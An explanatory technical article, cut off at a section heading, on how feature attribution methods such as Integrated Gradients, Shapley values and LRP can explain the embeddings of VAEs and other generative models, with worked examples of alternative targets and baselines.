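# Explaining the embedding step of generative models through feature attribution

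## Generative models with an embedding, and what attribution measures

A generative model produces new data that resemble its training data, such as pictures of faces or gene expression profiles, which record how active each gene in a cell is. Some generative models compress an input x, which may have thousands of features, into a short vector z, called the embedding or latent code, and can generate data from such vectors. Each number in the embedding is a coordinate, written z_j.

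Feature attribution methods explain a number that a model computes by scoring each input feature's contribution to it. Most of them come from work on classifiers, where the number is a score for something named, such as "cat" or a disease, whereas the coordinates of an embedding have no names. In *PAUSE*, a method for analysing gene expression without labels, Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023) point out that the embeddings of models trained this way have no inherent biological meaning. A biologist who wants to know which genes a coordinate stands for has to find out after training, and attribution is one way to try.

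### Which models have an embedding

The simplest model with an explicit embedding is the autoencoder, which *Interpretable generative deep learning* (Treppner, Binder and Hess, 2022) describes as a neural network with a narrow intermediate layer, the bottleneck. The layers before the bottleneck form the encoder, which maps x to z. The layers after it form the generator, usually called the decoder in an autoencoder, which maps z to a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to bring x̂ close to x. Because the bottleneck holds far fewer numbers than the input, the network can reconstruct x well only by exploiting redundancy in the data.

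An ordinary autoencoder can compress data, but it has no rule for choosing a new z to generate from. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which provides such a rule. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single embedding, and training keeps these distributions close to a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is usually a standard normal distribution for each coordinate. To generate, a user draws z from the prior and runs the generator on it.

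A plain generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator and no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train the generator G against a second network, the discriminator D, which outputs the probability that an example is real. The two networks pull one objective in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D:  E_x(log D(x)) + E_z(log(1 − D(G(z))))

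Here E_x averages over real data and E_z averages over noise vectors z drawn from a fixed prior. Every generated image therefore has a z, but the model does not compute one for a real photograph. A user can later train another network to predict z from x, but explaining that network's predictions reveals little about the GAN. For a plain GAN, attribution can only measure how z affects the output.

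In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed latent diffusion, which generates images inside the embedding space of an autoencoder. The autoencoder is trained first and then stays fixed while a second network, the diffusion model, learns to predict the noise in a noisy z. Generation starts from pure noise, removes it step by step, and runs the result through the decoder once. The embedding is a small grid, so each coordinate corresponds to a place in the image. With a downsampling factor of 8, for example, a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with several numbers at each position. In one of the two variants that Rombach and colleagues test, the autoencoder's training also includes a slight penalty that draws the embedding towards a standard normal distribution, as in a VAE.

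### One training step of a variational autoencoder

Take one input x. The encoder, with weights φ, outputs two numbers for every coordinate, a mean μ_j(x) and a spread σ_j(x). The training program then draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and forms, coordinate by coordinate,

z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε

The generator, with weights θ, turns this z into a reconstruction x̂ (strictly, into a probability distribution over data, written p_θ(x|z), with x̂ at its centre). The loss for this input is

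L(x) = −E(log p_θ(x|z)) + KL(q_φ(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E averages over the noise ε, q_φ(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior. Kingma and Welling write the same expression with the opposite sign, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, and maximise it. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. If the generator's distribution is normal with a fixed width, this term is the squared difference between x and x̂, up to a scale factor and a constant.

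The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. For normal distributions it has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

A coordinate with μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 adds nothing to this sum, while one with μ_j = 2 and σ_j = 0.5 adds about 2.3. If the encoder outputs μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 for every input, the coordinate carries no information about the input. Storing information in a coordinate raises one part of the loss, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more.

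We write z this way because training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the encoder's weights, and a direct random draw has no usable derivative. When all the randomness is in ε, z is a differentiable function of μ and σ, so the gradient can pass through it into the encoder.

Both networks then learn from the one loss. The generator's weights θ enter only the reconstruction error. The encoder's weights φ enter the divergence directly and the reconstruction error by way of z, so that by the chain rule

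∂(reconstruction error)/∂φ = ∂(reconstruction error)/∂z · ∂z/∂φ

The factor ∂(reconstruction error)/∂z depends on the generator, so training can move the same encoder in opposite directions on the same input if the generator differs. Suppose the data have one feature, the encoder is z = a·x, and the generator is x̂ = b·z, with no noise or divergence term. The squared error is (x − abx)², and its derivative with respect to a is −2bx(x − abx). For x = 1 and a = 0.5, the derivative is −1 when b = 1, so the training step raises a, and +3 when b = −1, so the step lowers a.

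Kingma and Welling's algorithm trains the encoder and generator jointly. Each step takes a batch of inputs (100 in their experiments), draws one noise vector per input, computes the gradient of the shared objective with respect to θ and φ, and updates both sets of weights together. The older wake-sleep algorithm, which they use for comparison, also trains both at the same time, but its two objectives do not together form a bound on the probability of the data.

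### Target, baseline and completeness

An attribution method explains a single number F(x), called the target. In a VAE, the target could be the mean of one coordinate, μ_j(x). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (A_1, …, A_n), where A_i is the contribution of feature x_i to F(x) relative to a baseline input x′.

They justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A network cannot take an input with a feature missing, so some value must stand in for absence, often black for images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists other choices, including the mean of the data, random training examples and blurred copies of the input. For classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues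 recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, because the attributions then divide up the prediction itself. This advice works poorly for an encoder, because the VAE's loss does not require a black image's embedding to be zero in every coordinate. The attributions then explain the difference between the input's embedding and the baseline's.

Completeness is the property that the scores add up to this difference:

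Σ_i A_i = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness determines the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey give a small example with F(x_1, x_2) = x_1·x_2 at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients, a method explained below, gives each feature ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), it gives the scores 0 and 1, because only the second feature has changed. Both results satisfy completeness, and neither is a mistake, because they compare the same input with different baselines.

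### Four ways to compute the scores

Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the target in that feature:

A_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

Multiplying each slope by its input can reverse the ranking of the inputs. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, for someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, but the first contributes more to the final capital, 105,000 dollars compared with 10,000. The contributions are usually more useful for explaining a value that a model has already computed.

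The method's weakness is that it uses the slope at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x, the only feature, gets a score of zero even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised f from 0 to 1.

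Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The average slope of f between 0 and 2 is ½, so the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in f. Completeness holds for any F that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, by the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

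Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the value of the target when only the features in the set S are present. Then

A_i = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out feature i. In words: switch the features on one at a time, note how much the target changes when feature i arrives, and average over all orders of arrival. The scores sum to the value with all features present minus the value with none. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the work that introduced the SHAP methods, require the corresponding property under the name local accuracy. The exact sum needs 2ⁿ evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above 20 features, so practical versions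 sample.

The formula also does not define "absent". One can set the missing features to their baseline values, average over values from the data, or average only over values that fit the features still present. The two averages agree when the features are independent. Expression levels of genes in the same process tend to rise and fall together, so the choice can change the result for expression data.

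Even with the same baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ. For F = min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3) and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 if either feature is left at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

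Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It assigns the target unit a relevance equal to its own value and passes relevance down layer by layer. If unit i has activation h_i and feeds unit j with weight w_ij, and unit j has a constant term (bias) b_j, then

R_i = Σ_j ( h_i·w_ij / (Σ_k h_k·w_kj + b_j) ) · R_j

so that each unit receives relevance in proportion to its share of the input to the unit above. The common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to prevent division by something close to zero. The relevance that reaches the input layer is the attribution. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, runs the baseline through the network as well and distributes differences in activation instead of activations. Its scores are meant to sum to F(x) − F(x′).

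Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, although its rules don't look like gradients. They also prove that it equals gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs. On such a network, it therefore fails in the same way as gradient times input. For example, to compute f at x = 2, a network forms ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 and subtracts it from the constant 1, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to x. Sarpong and Commey treat LRP as complete because each layer passes on all the relevance it receives. In a network with biases, this holds only if one counts the relevance that the biases absorb.

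| Method | Comparison | Do the scores sum to the change in the target? | Score of x for f at x = 2, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | implicitly zero | for linear functions and for ReLU networks without biases | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline of the user's choice | yes | 1 |
| Shapley values | set by the meaning of "absent" | yes | 1 |
| ε-LRP | none stated | if no bias absorbs relevance | 0 |
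| DeepLIFT | baseline of the user's choice | yes, except where units multiply each other | 1 |

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was mostly a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients in their experiments, but that it broke down on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both LRP and DeepLIFT can produce different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, because the rules depend on how the network computes its output.

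They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the canonical choice among methods that integrate along a path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness again from other sets of axioms. The choice of axioms remains a matter of judgement, so a score is of little use to a reader who does not know the target, baseline and method behind it.

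None of these differences arises when the model is linear. For example, take the encoder z = x with two features, the input x = (3, 4) and the baseline (0, 0). The first coordinate, z_1 = x_1 = 3, has slope 1 in x_1 and 0 in x_2, so gradient times input gives the scores 3·1 = 3 and 4·0 = 0. Integrated Gradients also gives (3, 0), because the slope is the same everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 4). Changing x_1 from 0 to 3 adds 3 whether x_2 is 0 or 4, and changing x_2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (3, 0) too. LRP and DeepLIFT assign all of the relevance, 3, to x_1, the only feature connected to z_1. For the second coordinate, every method gives (0, 4). The scores for each coordinate sum to its value, 3 for z_1 and 4 for z_2. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the methods that accept a baseline would give (2, 0) for z_1 and (0, 3) for z_2.

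### Principal component analysis as the standard to match

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear method that analysts used to compress data long before deep autoencoders, and it has an encoder and a generator of its own. PCA finds perpendicular directions in the data, the components, such that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. If m_i is the mean of feature i and w_ij the weight of feature i in component j, then

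z_j = Σ_i w_ij·(x_i − m_i)  and  x̂_i = m_i + Σ_j w_ij·z_j

The weight w_ij, called the loading, measures both how strongly coordinate j drives output feature i and how strongly feature i drives coordinate j. With the means subtracted from the data and a baseline of zero, every method in the table gives feature i the attribution w_ij·(x_i − m_i) for coordinate j. Treppner and colleagues plot the first two components and draw the loadings as arrows, one for each gene. The direction and length of an arrow show which way and how far a cell would move in the plot if the expression of that gene changed.

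PCA also ranks its components by eigenvalue, which is the variance of the data along each component. For two genes with variance 2 each and covariance 1, the component that adds them has eigenvalue 3 and the component that subtracts them has eigenvalue 1, so the first accounts for three quarters of the variance. Unless two eigenvalues are equal, this ordering also determines the axes. Many nonlinear models lack this guarantee, and their coordinates may rotate between training runs.

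Janizek and colleagues describe the routine that these two properties support in gene expression work. The analyst compresses the data, selects the components with the largest eigenvalues, finds the genes with large loadings, and checks whether those genes belong to a known biological process. A deep autoencoder can do the compression instead and reconstructs expression with high fidelity, but it has no eigenvalues for ranking its coordinates and no loadings for interpreting them. *PAUSE* tries to restore both abilities with attribution. It divides the reconstruction error among the coordinates to rank them, and divides each coordinate's value among the genes to interpret it.

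The reason to give up PCA is that it captures only linear relations. Treppner and colleagues imagine two genes that have an effect only while a third is active. A single linear coordinate is just a weighted sum of the three expression levels, so it may be much the same whether the pathway is on or off. A single nonlinear coordinate can represent the expression of the two genes conditional on the third being active. The two approaches are still related. Kingma and Welling note that earlier work had shown PCA to be the maximum-likelihood solution of a linear generative model with a standard normal prior, in the limit where the noise in the data goes to zero.

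In PCA, the same table of loadings shows both which input features determine the embedding and how the embedding affects the generator's output. In a VAE, these depend on different functions, the encoder and the generator, which have separate weights. *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (2019), for instance, computes an attention map for each coordinate from gradients that run from the coordinate back into the encoder, so it explains only what determines the embedding. Suppose the encoder z = x from the example is paired with a generator that swaps the coordinates, x̂ = (z_2, z_1). The attributions of z_1 to the input are still (3, 0), because they don't depend on the generator, but changing z_1 now changes only the second output feature.

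## Choosing the quantity to attribute

Choosing a target is easy for a classifier because its outputs are named. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask which features raised either risk, or which explain the difference between the two (the treatment effect). An embedding is a vector, so the analyst first has to decide how to reduce it to a single number.

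Many of the proposed targets are weighted sums of the coordinates,

F(u) = w·f(u) = Σ_j w_j·f_j(u)

where f is the encoder (in a VAE, usually its mean μ), u is any input and w is a fixed vector of weights. These targets differ only in w. Most attribution methods are linear, which means that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. For such a method, the scores of F are the scores of the separate coordinates, added up with the weights w_j.

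### A single coordinate

The simplest choice sets one weight to 1 and the others to 0, so that F(u) = μ_j(u). The scores then show which input features changed coordinate j from its baseline value to its value at x. The mean is a better target than the sampled z_j, which also contains the random noise ε.

In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) object that such an explanation is useless to people unless the coordinate has a natural meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar found the maps of single coordinates hard to interpret even in VAEs designed to give each coordinate its own meaning. There may also be too many maps to look at. In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) examined image networks with embeddings of 512, 2,048 and 9,216 numbers.

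Bertolini and colleagues therefore compute one map per coordinate and merge the maps pixel by pixel. They compare merging by the mean of the scores, by the mean of their absolute values, and by their variance. Suppose an embedding has four coordinates, and one pixel has the scores −1, 1, 0 and 0. The positive and negative scores cancel, so the mean is 0, the same as for a pixel that affects no coordinate. The mean absolute value is ½ and the variance is ⅔. A pixel with the scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 has a mean of ¾ but a variance of only ¼.

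Absolute values avoid cancellation, but they produce dense maps, since a pixel gets zero only if all its scores are zero. Bertolini and colleagues propose the variance because it gives sparser maps. If the scores s lie between 0 and 1, then s² ≤ s, so the variance, E(s²) − E(s)², cannot exceed the mean E(s). To find the features that dominate an embedding, Bertolini and colleagues recommend combining absolute values and variance, one across a layer's channels and the other across the coordinates. Absolute values at both steps help find features that the embedding misses.

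The variance gives sparse attributions, but it can miss pixels that matter to the embedding. A pixel on which all four coordinates depend equally, with scores 1, 1, 1 and 1, has a variance of zero. The variance is high where the scores differ most across coordinates, and these need not be the pixels that matter most to the embedding. It also depends on the signs of the coordinates, which are arbitrary in a VAE because the encoder can negate a coordinate and the generator can undo the change without affecting the loss. For example, negating the first coordinate turns the scores −1, 1, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean rises from 0 to ½ and the variance falls from ⅔ to ⅓, while the mean absolute value stays at ½.

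Only the mean preserves completeness, because it is the attribution of the average of the coordinates. For the encoder z = x from the previous section, with the input (3, 4) and a zero baseline, the maps of the two coordinates are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their mean is (1.5, 2), which sums to 3.5, the average of 3 and 4. The absolute and variance maps don't divide up any number the model computes.

### Similarity to the input's own embedding

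Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid choosing among the coordinates by weighting each one by its own value at x. Their label-free target is

g_x(u) = f(x)·f(u) = Σ_j f_j(x)·f_j(u)

with x fixed. The attribution method varies only u, and evaluates the scores at u = x. The idea comes from classifiers, where one could weight the map for each class by the probability of that class. Because of linearity, a single attribution run on g_x gives the same result as a separate run for every coordinate followed by a weighted sum.

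The completeness proof takes two steps. A complete method applied to g_x gives scores b_i that sum to g_x(x) − b_0, where b_0 is a constant that depends on the method and its baseline. At u = x the target is the dot product of the embedding with itself, which is its squared length, so

Σ_i b_i = f(x)·f(x) − b_0 = ‖f(x)‖² − b_0

For Integrated Gradients with baseline x′, the constant is f(x)·f(x′). For SHAP it is the average of g_x over the data.

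In the running example, f(x) = (3, 4) and g_x(u) = 3u_1 + 4u_2. With a zero baseline, the first feature contributes 3·3 = 9 and the second 4·4 = 16, and the scores sum to 25, the squared length of (3, 4). The weighted sum of the two coordinates' maps gives the same result, 3·(3, 0) + 4·(0, 4) = (9, 16). With the baseline (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 3·2 = 6 and 4·3 = 12, which sum to 18, or 25 − 7. These scores depend on keeping x fixed. If both factors varied, the target would be u_1² + u_2², and gradient times input would give 18 and 32, twice the correct scores.

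This target suits an analyst who wants to know which features determine x's position in the embedding space but doesn't need to know what the coordinates represent. Another advantage is that rotating the embedding space doesn't change the score. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the score by masking the highest-scoring pixels, which moved the embedding further than masking random pixels did.

They also used it to compare encoders. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they trained three autoencoders with embeddings of four numbers: one to reconstruct the image, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing pixels. They also trained a classifier with the same encoder architecture. The correlations between the encoders' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that encoders trained for different tasks differ in which parts of the image they use, about as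 much as two human viewers do. They only compared encoders trained for different tasks, so the results don't show how much two encoders trained for the same task would differ by chance.

Weighting a coordinate by its own value makes sense for units that are zero when inactive, the case Crabbé and van der Schaar use to justify the sum. It makes less sense for a VAE, where zero is the centre of the prior and an ordinary value for a coordinate. For example, if an encoder has the single coordinate z = x_1 − x_2 and the input is (4, 4), the features cancel, so the coordinate and both label-free scores are 0, even though changing either feature alone would change the coordinate. Large coordinates instead inflate the scores. If the second coordinate of the running example were 10·x_2, the scores would be 9 and 1,600.

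Lin and colleagues criticise the target on other grounds. Similarity to the input's own embedding may mean little to a person, and the features that increase it may merely distinguish the input from meaningless noise. They let the user choose two sets of examples instead: a corpus, which the input should resemble, and a foil, which it should not. A user could ask, for example, which pixels make an X-ray resemble abnormal X-rays more than normal ones. The target is

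F(u) = average over the corpus of cos(f(u), f(c)) − average over the foil of cos(f(u), f(v))

where c and v are corpus and foil examples, and the cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. The formula reduces to the dot product of the direction of f(u) with a fixed vector that points towards the corpus and away from the foil.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of the embedding's length, but the simplest attribution methods fail when the input is compared with itself. The cosine of an embedding with itself is 1, its maximum, so the gradient is zero for every feature and gradient times input gives every feature a score of zero. Integrated Gradients and methods that remove features still work because they compare x with a different input.

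Lin and colleagues tested their target by starting from a blurred image, revealing the pixels in order of their scores, and recording the predicted probability of the corpus class. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. With Integrated Gradients on X-rays of bones and joints, the area was 0.807 for their target and 0.631 for similarity to the input itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their target did slightly worse, with 0.386 compared with 0.403. The test somewhat favours their target, because the result is better when the highest-scored pixels indicate the corpus class, and similarity to the input itself contains no information about that class. None of the three networks in these tests has a generator.

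### A concept score

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, proposed a similar target for VAEs. The user picks a concept, such as "smiling", and sorts examples into those that show it and those that don't. The concept vector is the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups:

z_c = mean embedding with the concept − mean embedding without it

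The concept score of an input x is S = z_c·f(x), where z_c is the concept vector and f(x) is the embedding of x. The score serves the same purpose as a classifier's output for a class, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is the concept saliency map. Other researchers had already used concept vectors to edit images. For example, adding the "smile" vector to the embedding of a face and running the generator produces a smiling version of the same face. The vector therefore has a visible effect, unlike most single coordinates of the embedding.

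Brocki and Chung trained a VAE with an embedding of 400 numbers on CelebA, a set of 202,593 face photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". They averaged over 2,000 images per attribute. The maps for hats and eyebrows highlighted the expected regions. For smiles, the highlighted region depended on the gradient method. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, highlighted the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient, which discards gradients below a threshold, highlighted the teeth and cheeks.

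The maps also failed on dark features. For eyeglasses, they highlighted the right region of the face but not the glasses themselves. To find the cause, Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into one set of images and black squares into another, and computed the concept scores of 20,000 images for each colour, half of them with a square. The saliency map highlighted the blue square but only parts of the edges of the black one. The scores clearly separated images with a square from those without for both colours, so the fault lay in the gradients. The gradients probably failed because both methods pass a gradient back only if its product with the unit's value is large enough, and that product is zero for a black pixel with value zero.

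A second experiment used gene expression measured at 267 spots across a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. The data had no labels, so Brocki and Chung started from three genes known to be active in particular layers of the tissue. For each gene, they averaged the embeddings of the 50 genes most strongly correlated with it and used the average as the concept vector for its layer. The map for another gene, *Itm2b*, then highlighted the inner layer of the tissue and almost nothing else. In this VAE each gene is an example and each spot is a feature, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The scores therefore show where in the tissue a gene resembles a layer's pattern, but a biologist can't use them to find out which genes a coordinate stands for. Brocki and Chung judged the maps in both experiments by eye.

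The main weakness of a concept vector is that it contains every difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to the concept. In the running example, suppose the images with the concept have the average embedding (2, 1) and those without it have (0, 1). The concept vector is (2, 0), the score of x = (3, 4) is 6, and the first feature gets all of it. If images with the concept also tend to have a higher second feature, so that their average is (2, 2), the vector becomes (2, 1), the score becomes 10, and the second feature gets 4 of it. Brocki and Chung mention "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" as attributes that overlap like this in CelebA. A map for lipstick may highlight the eyes because people who wear lipstick often wear eye makeup too.

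### The divergence between two inputs

All of these targets use only the encoder's mean. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, compare the encoder's whole distributions for two inputs:

d(u) = KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z|u) )

Here x is the original input and stays fixed, and u is the input whose features receive the scores. When the two normal distributions have the same spreads σ_j, the formula reduces to

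d(u) = ½ Σ_j (μ_j(x) − μ_j(u))² / σ_j²

so a given difference counts for more when the encoder's distribution is narrow. A difference of 1 adds 0.5 to the divergence if σ_j = 1 and 50 if σ_j = 0.1.

Their model is a VAE with a classifier attached. The classifier can use only one set of coordinates, z_1, while the generator uses z_1 and the remaining set, z_2. To find out what the classifier ignores, they encode an image, change z_2 at random, and run the generator. This produces, for example, a differently shaped 3 that the classifier still labels as a 3. They then attribute the divergence between the original and the new image, using one set of coordinates at a time.

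Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez show the result for a handwritten 3 from MNIST, with a model that classified 98.2% of test digits correctly. When they applied four attribution methods directly to the classifier, all four highlighted the general central area of the digit. The divergence in z_2 highlighted the upper and lower strokes, which suggests that their shape doesn't affect the label. The divergence in z_1 highlighted the point where the two strokes meet. Changing z_1 instead of z_2 produces digits of other classes, and the resulting 0 lacked that meeting point. The divergence attributions are more specific than the direct ones, but the evidence is a few pictures of one digit.

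The baseline needs particular care with this target because it changes what the scores explain. For example, if the encoder is z = x with all spreads equal to 1, the original input is (3, 4) and the second input is (3, 6), the divergence is ½·(4 − 6)² = 2. With the original input as the baseline, where the divergence is zero, Integrated Gradients gives the scores (0, 2), which correctly assign the whole divergence to the second feature, the only one that differs. With a black image, (0, 0), as the baseline, the divergence falls from 12.5 to 2, and the scores (−4.5, −6) explain why the second input is closer to the original than a black image is.

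A related problem arises when the two inputs have the same distribution over z_1, which is what Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez aim for when they generate a new 3. The divergence is then at its minimum of zero, so its slope is also zero. Any scores from a complete method can reflect only the distance between the original and the baseline. They still prefer generated images to other real 3s from the test set, whose divergence is usually above zero. They argue that explaining this divergence might only show why one 3 looks slightly more like a 5 than another.

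### Similarity explained by pairs of features

Two images can have similar embeddings because a feature in one matches a feature in the other. Scores for the individual features of one image cannot represent this match. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides the similarity f(x)·f(y) of two inputs x and y among pairs of features, one from each input. Its method, BiLRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation.

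A linear encoder shows why pairs arise. Let the embedding be the single coordinate z = x_1 + x_2, and compare x = (3, 4) with y = (2, 1). The similarity is 7·3 = 21. Multiplying out (3 + 4)·(2 + 1) gives one term for each pair:

| | y_1 = 2 | y_2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 3 | 6 | 3 |
| x_2 = 4 | 8 | 4 |

The four scores sum to 21. For a deep network, BiLRP computes the LRP scores of every coordinate for both inputs and combines them:

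R_ik = Σ_j LRP_i(f_j, x) · LRP_k(f_j, y)

where R_ik is the score of the pair made up of feature i of x and feature k of y. Comparing x with itself in the linear example gives the pair scores 9, 12, 12 and 16. The rows sum to 21 and 28, which are the label-free scores of the two features. The label-free target thus measures how much each feature contributes to the similarity of x with itself, without saying which other features it combines with.

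Eberle and colleagues first derive rules that pass relevance from pairs of units to pairs of units in the layer below. Applying these rules directly would be impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. But they prove that the formula above gives exactly the same scores, and the computation it requires grows only with the length of the embedding. This helps with VAEs, whose embeddings are short.

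The scores sum to the similarity if the network uses ReLUs and has no biases. The label-free result doesn't need this restriction if the attribution method is complete. Other attribution methods can replace LRP in scoring the separate coordinates. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a version that integrates gradients along a path, and reports that researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders.

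The number of scores is a practical obstacle, since two images of 128 × 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of pixels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes the usual way to display the scores, as lines of different strengths between the matching parts of the two images.

Researchers have used BiLRP to find embeddings that are similar for the wrong reason. *Making ML models more transparent*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute whose members developed the method, describes a case in VGG-16, a widely used image network. An image and its rotated copy had similar embeddings, as they should, but the similarity came from a small circle at the centre of the image, which looks the same after rotation. The network had not recognised the rotated objects elsewhere. BIFOLD researchers also found that some similarities in CLIP, a newer and larger image model, came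 from matching text in the images.

VGG-16 is a classifier that was trained without a generator. A VAE's embedding must record where the objects are to reconstruct a rotated image, and training penalises an encoder that retains only the centre. A VAE's embeddings of the original and the rotated copy might therefore be less similar, or similar for another reason. The VGG-16 finding shows that a plausible similarity can have a bad explanation, but it is not evidence of how a jointly trained encoder behaves.

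### Stating what a score explains

For the input (3, 4), these targets have produced scores as different as (3, 0), (9, 16) and (6, 4), all correct. Giang Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that in language models a score has no fixed meaning until the researcher states what it explains. He calls this statement a contract and divides it into five parts: the number the method explains, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive a score.

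His argument starts from the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes its own earlier tokens as input. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token can receive a score, the French words before "noir" get much of the credit, because they help to predict the next word. If the French words are held fixed and only the English ones can receive a score, the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but someone who uses the first to judge the role of the English sentence will wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

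Nguyen measured the size of such effects with Integrated Gradients on a language model's short answers to 120 questions. When all tokens could receive a score, the model's own earlier words got 29% of the total and the question got 25%. Fixing the earlier words changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The rank correlation between attributions for a token's probability and for the logarithm of that probability was only 0.47, even though the two quantities always rise and fall together. These results come from one attribution method and one model, so the effects may differ in size for encoders.

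Part of the argument does not apply to encoders. An encoder computes the embedding in one pass and does not use it as input, so none of the attribution goes to the encoder's own output instead of the original input. In this respect it resembles a classifier, which Nguyen treats as the simple case. The generation process becomes relevant again when the target depends on the generator, as the reconstruction error does, and especially in latent diffusion, where generation takes many steps.

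The other parts apply directly. In the running example, fixing x in the label-free target changed the scores from (18, 32) to (9, 16). For each target, the table lists what stays fixed and what receives a score, again with the encoder z = x and the input (3, 4).

| Target | What stays fixed | What receives a score | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate z_1 | nothing | features of x | 3, 0 |
| Label-free | the embedding of x in one factor | features of x | 9, 16 |
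| Concept score, z_c = (2, 0) | the concept vector | features of x | 6, 0 |
| Divergence from x, baseline x | the distribution for x | features of the second input, (3, 6) | 0, 2 |
| BiLRP | nothing | pairs of features from x and (2, 1) | 6 and 4 for matching features, 0 for the rest |

A classifier's output is named by its class, but an embedding coordinate has no such name. A biologist can state that she is explaining μ_7(x) using Integrated Gradients, with the average expression profile as the baseline, and still not know what coordinate 7 represents. Her statement fully specifies what she is explaining and prevents readers from mistaking the scores for an explanation of something else. A concept score does have a name, chosen by the people who sorted the examples into groups, but the concept vector may also contain other differences between those groups.

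## Attributing the embedding to the input through the encoder

Once the analyst has chosen a target such as μ_j(x), attribution works on the encoder as it does on any other network with a numerical output. The calculation does not use the generator, although training the two jointly shaped the encoder's weights.

### One run, step by step

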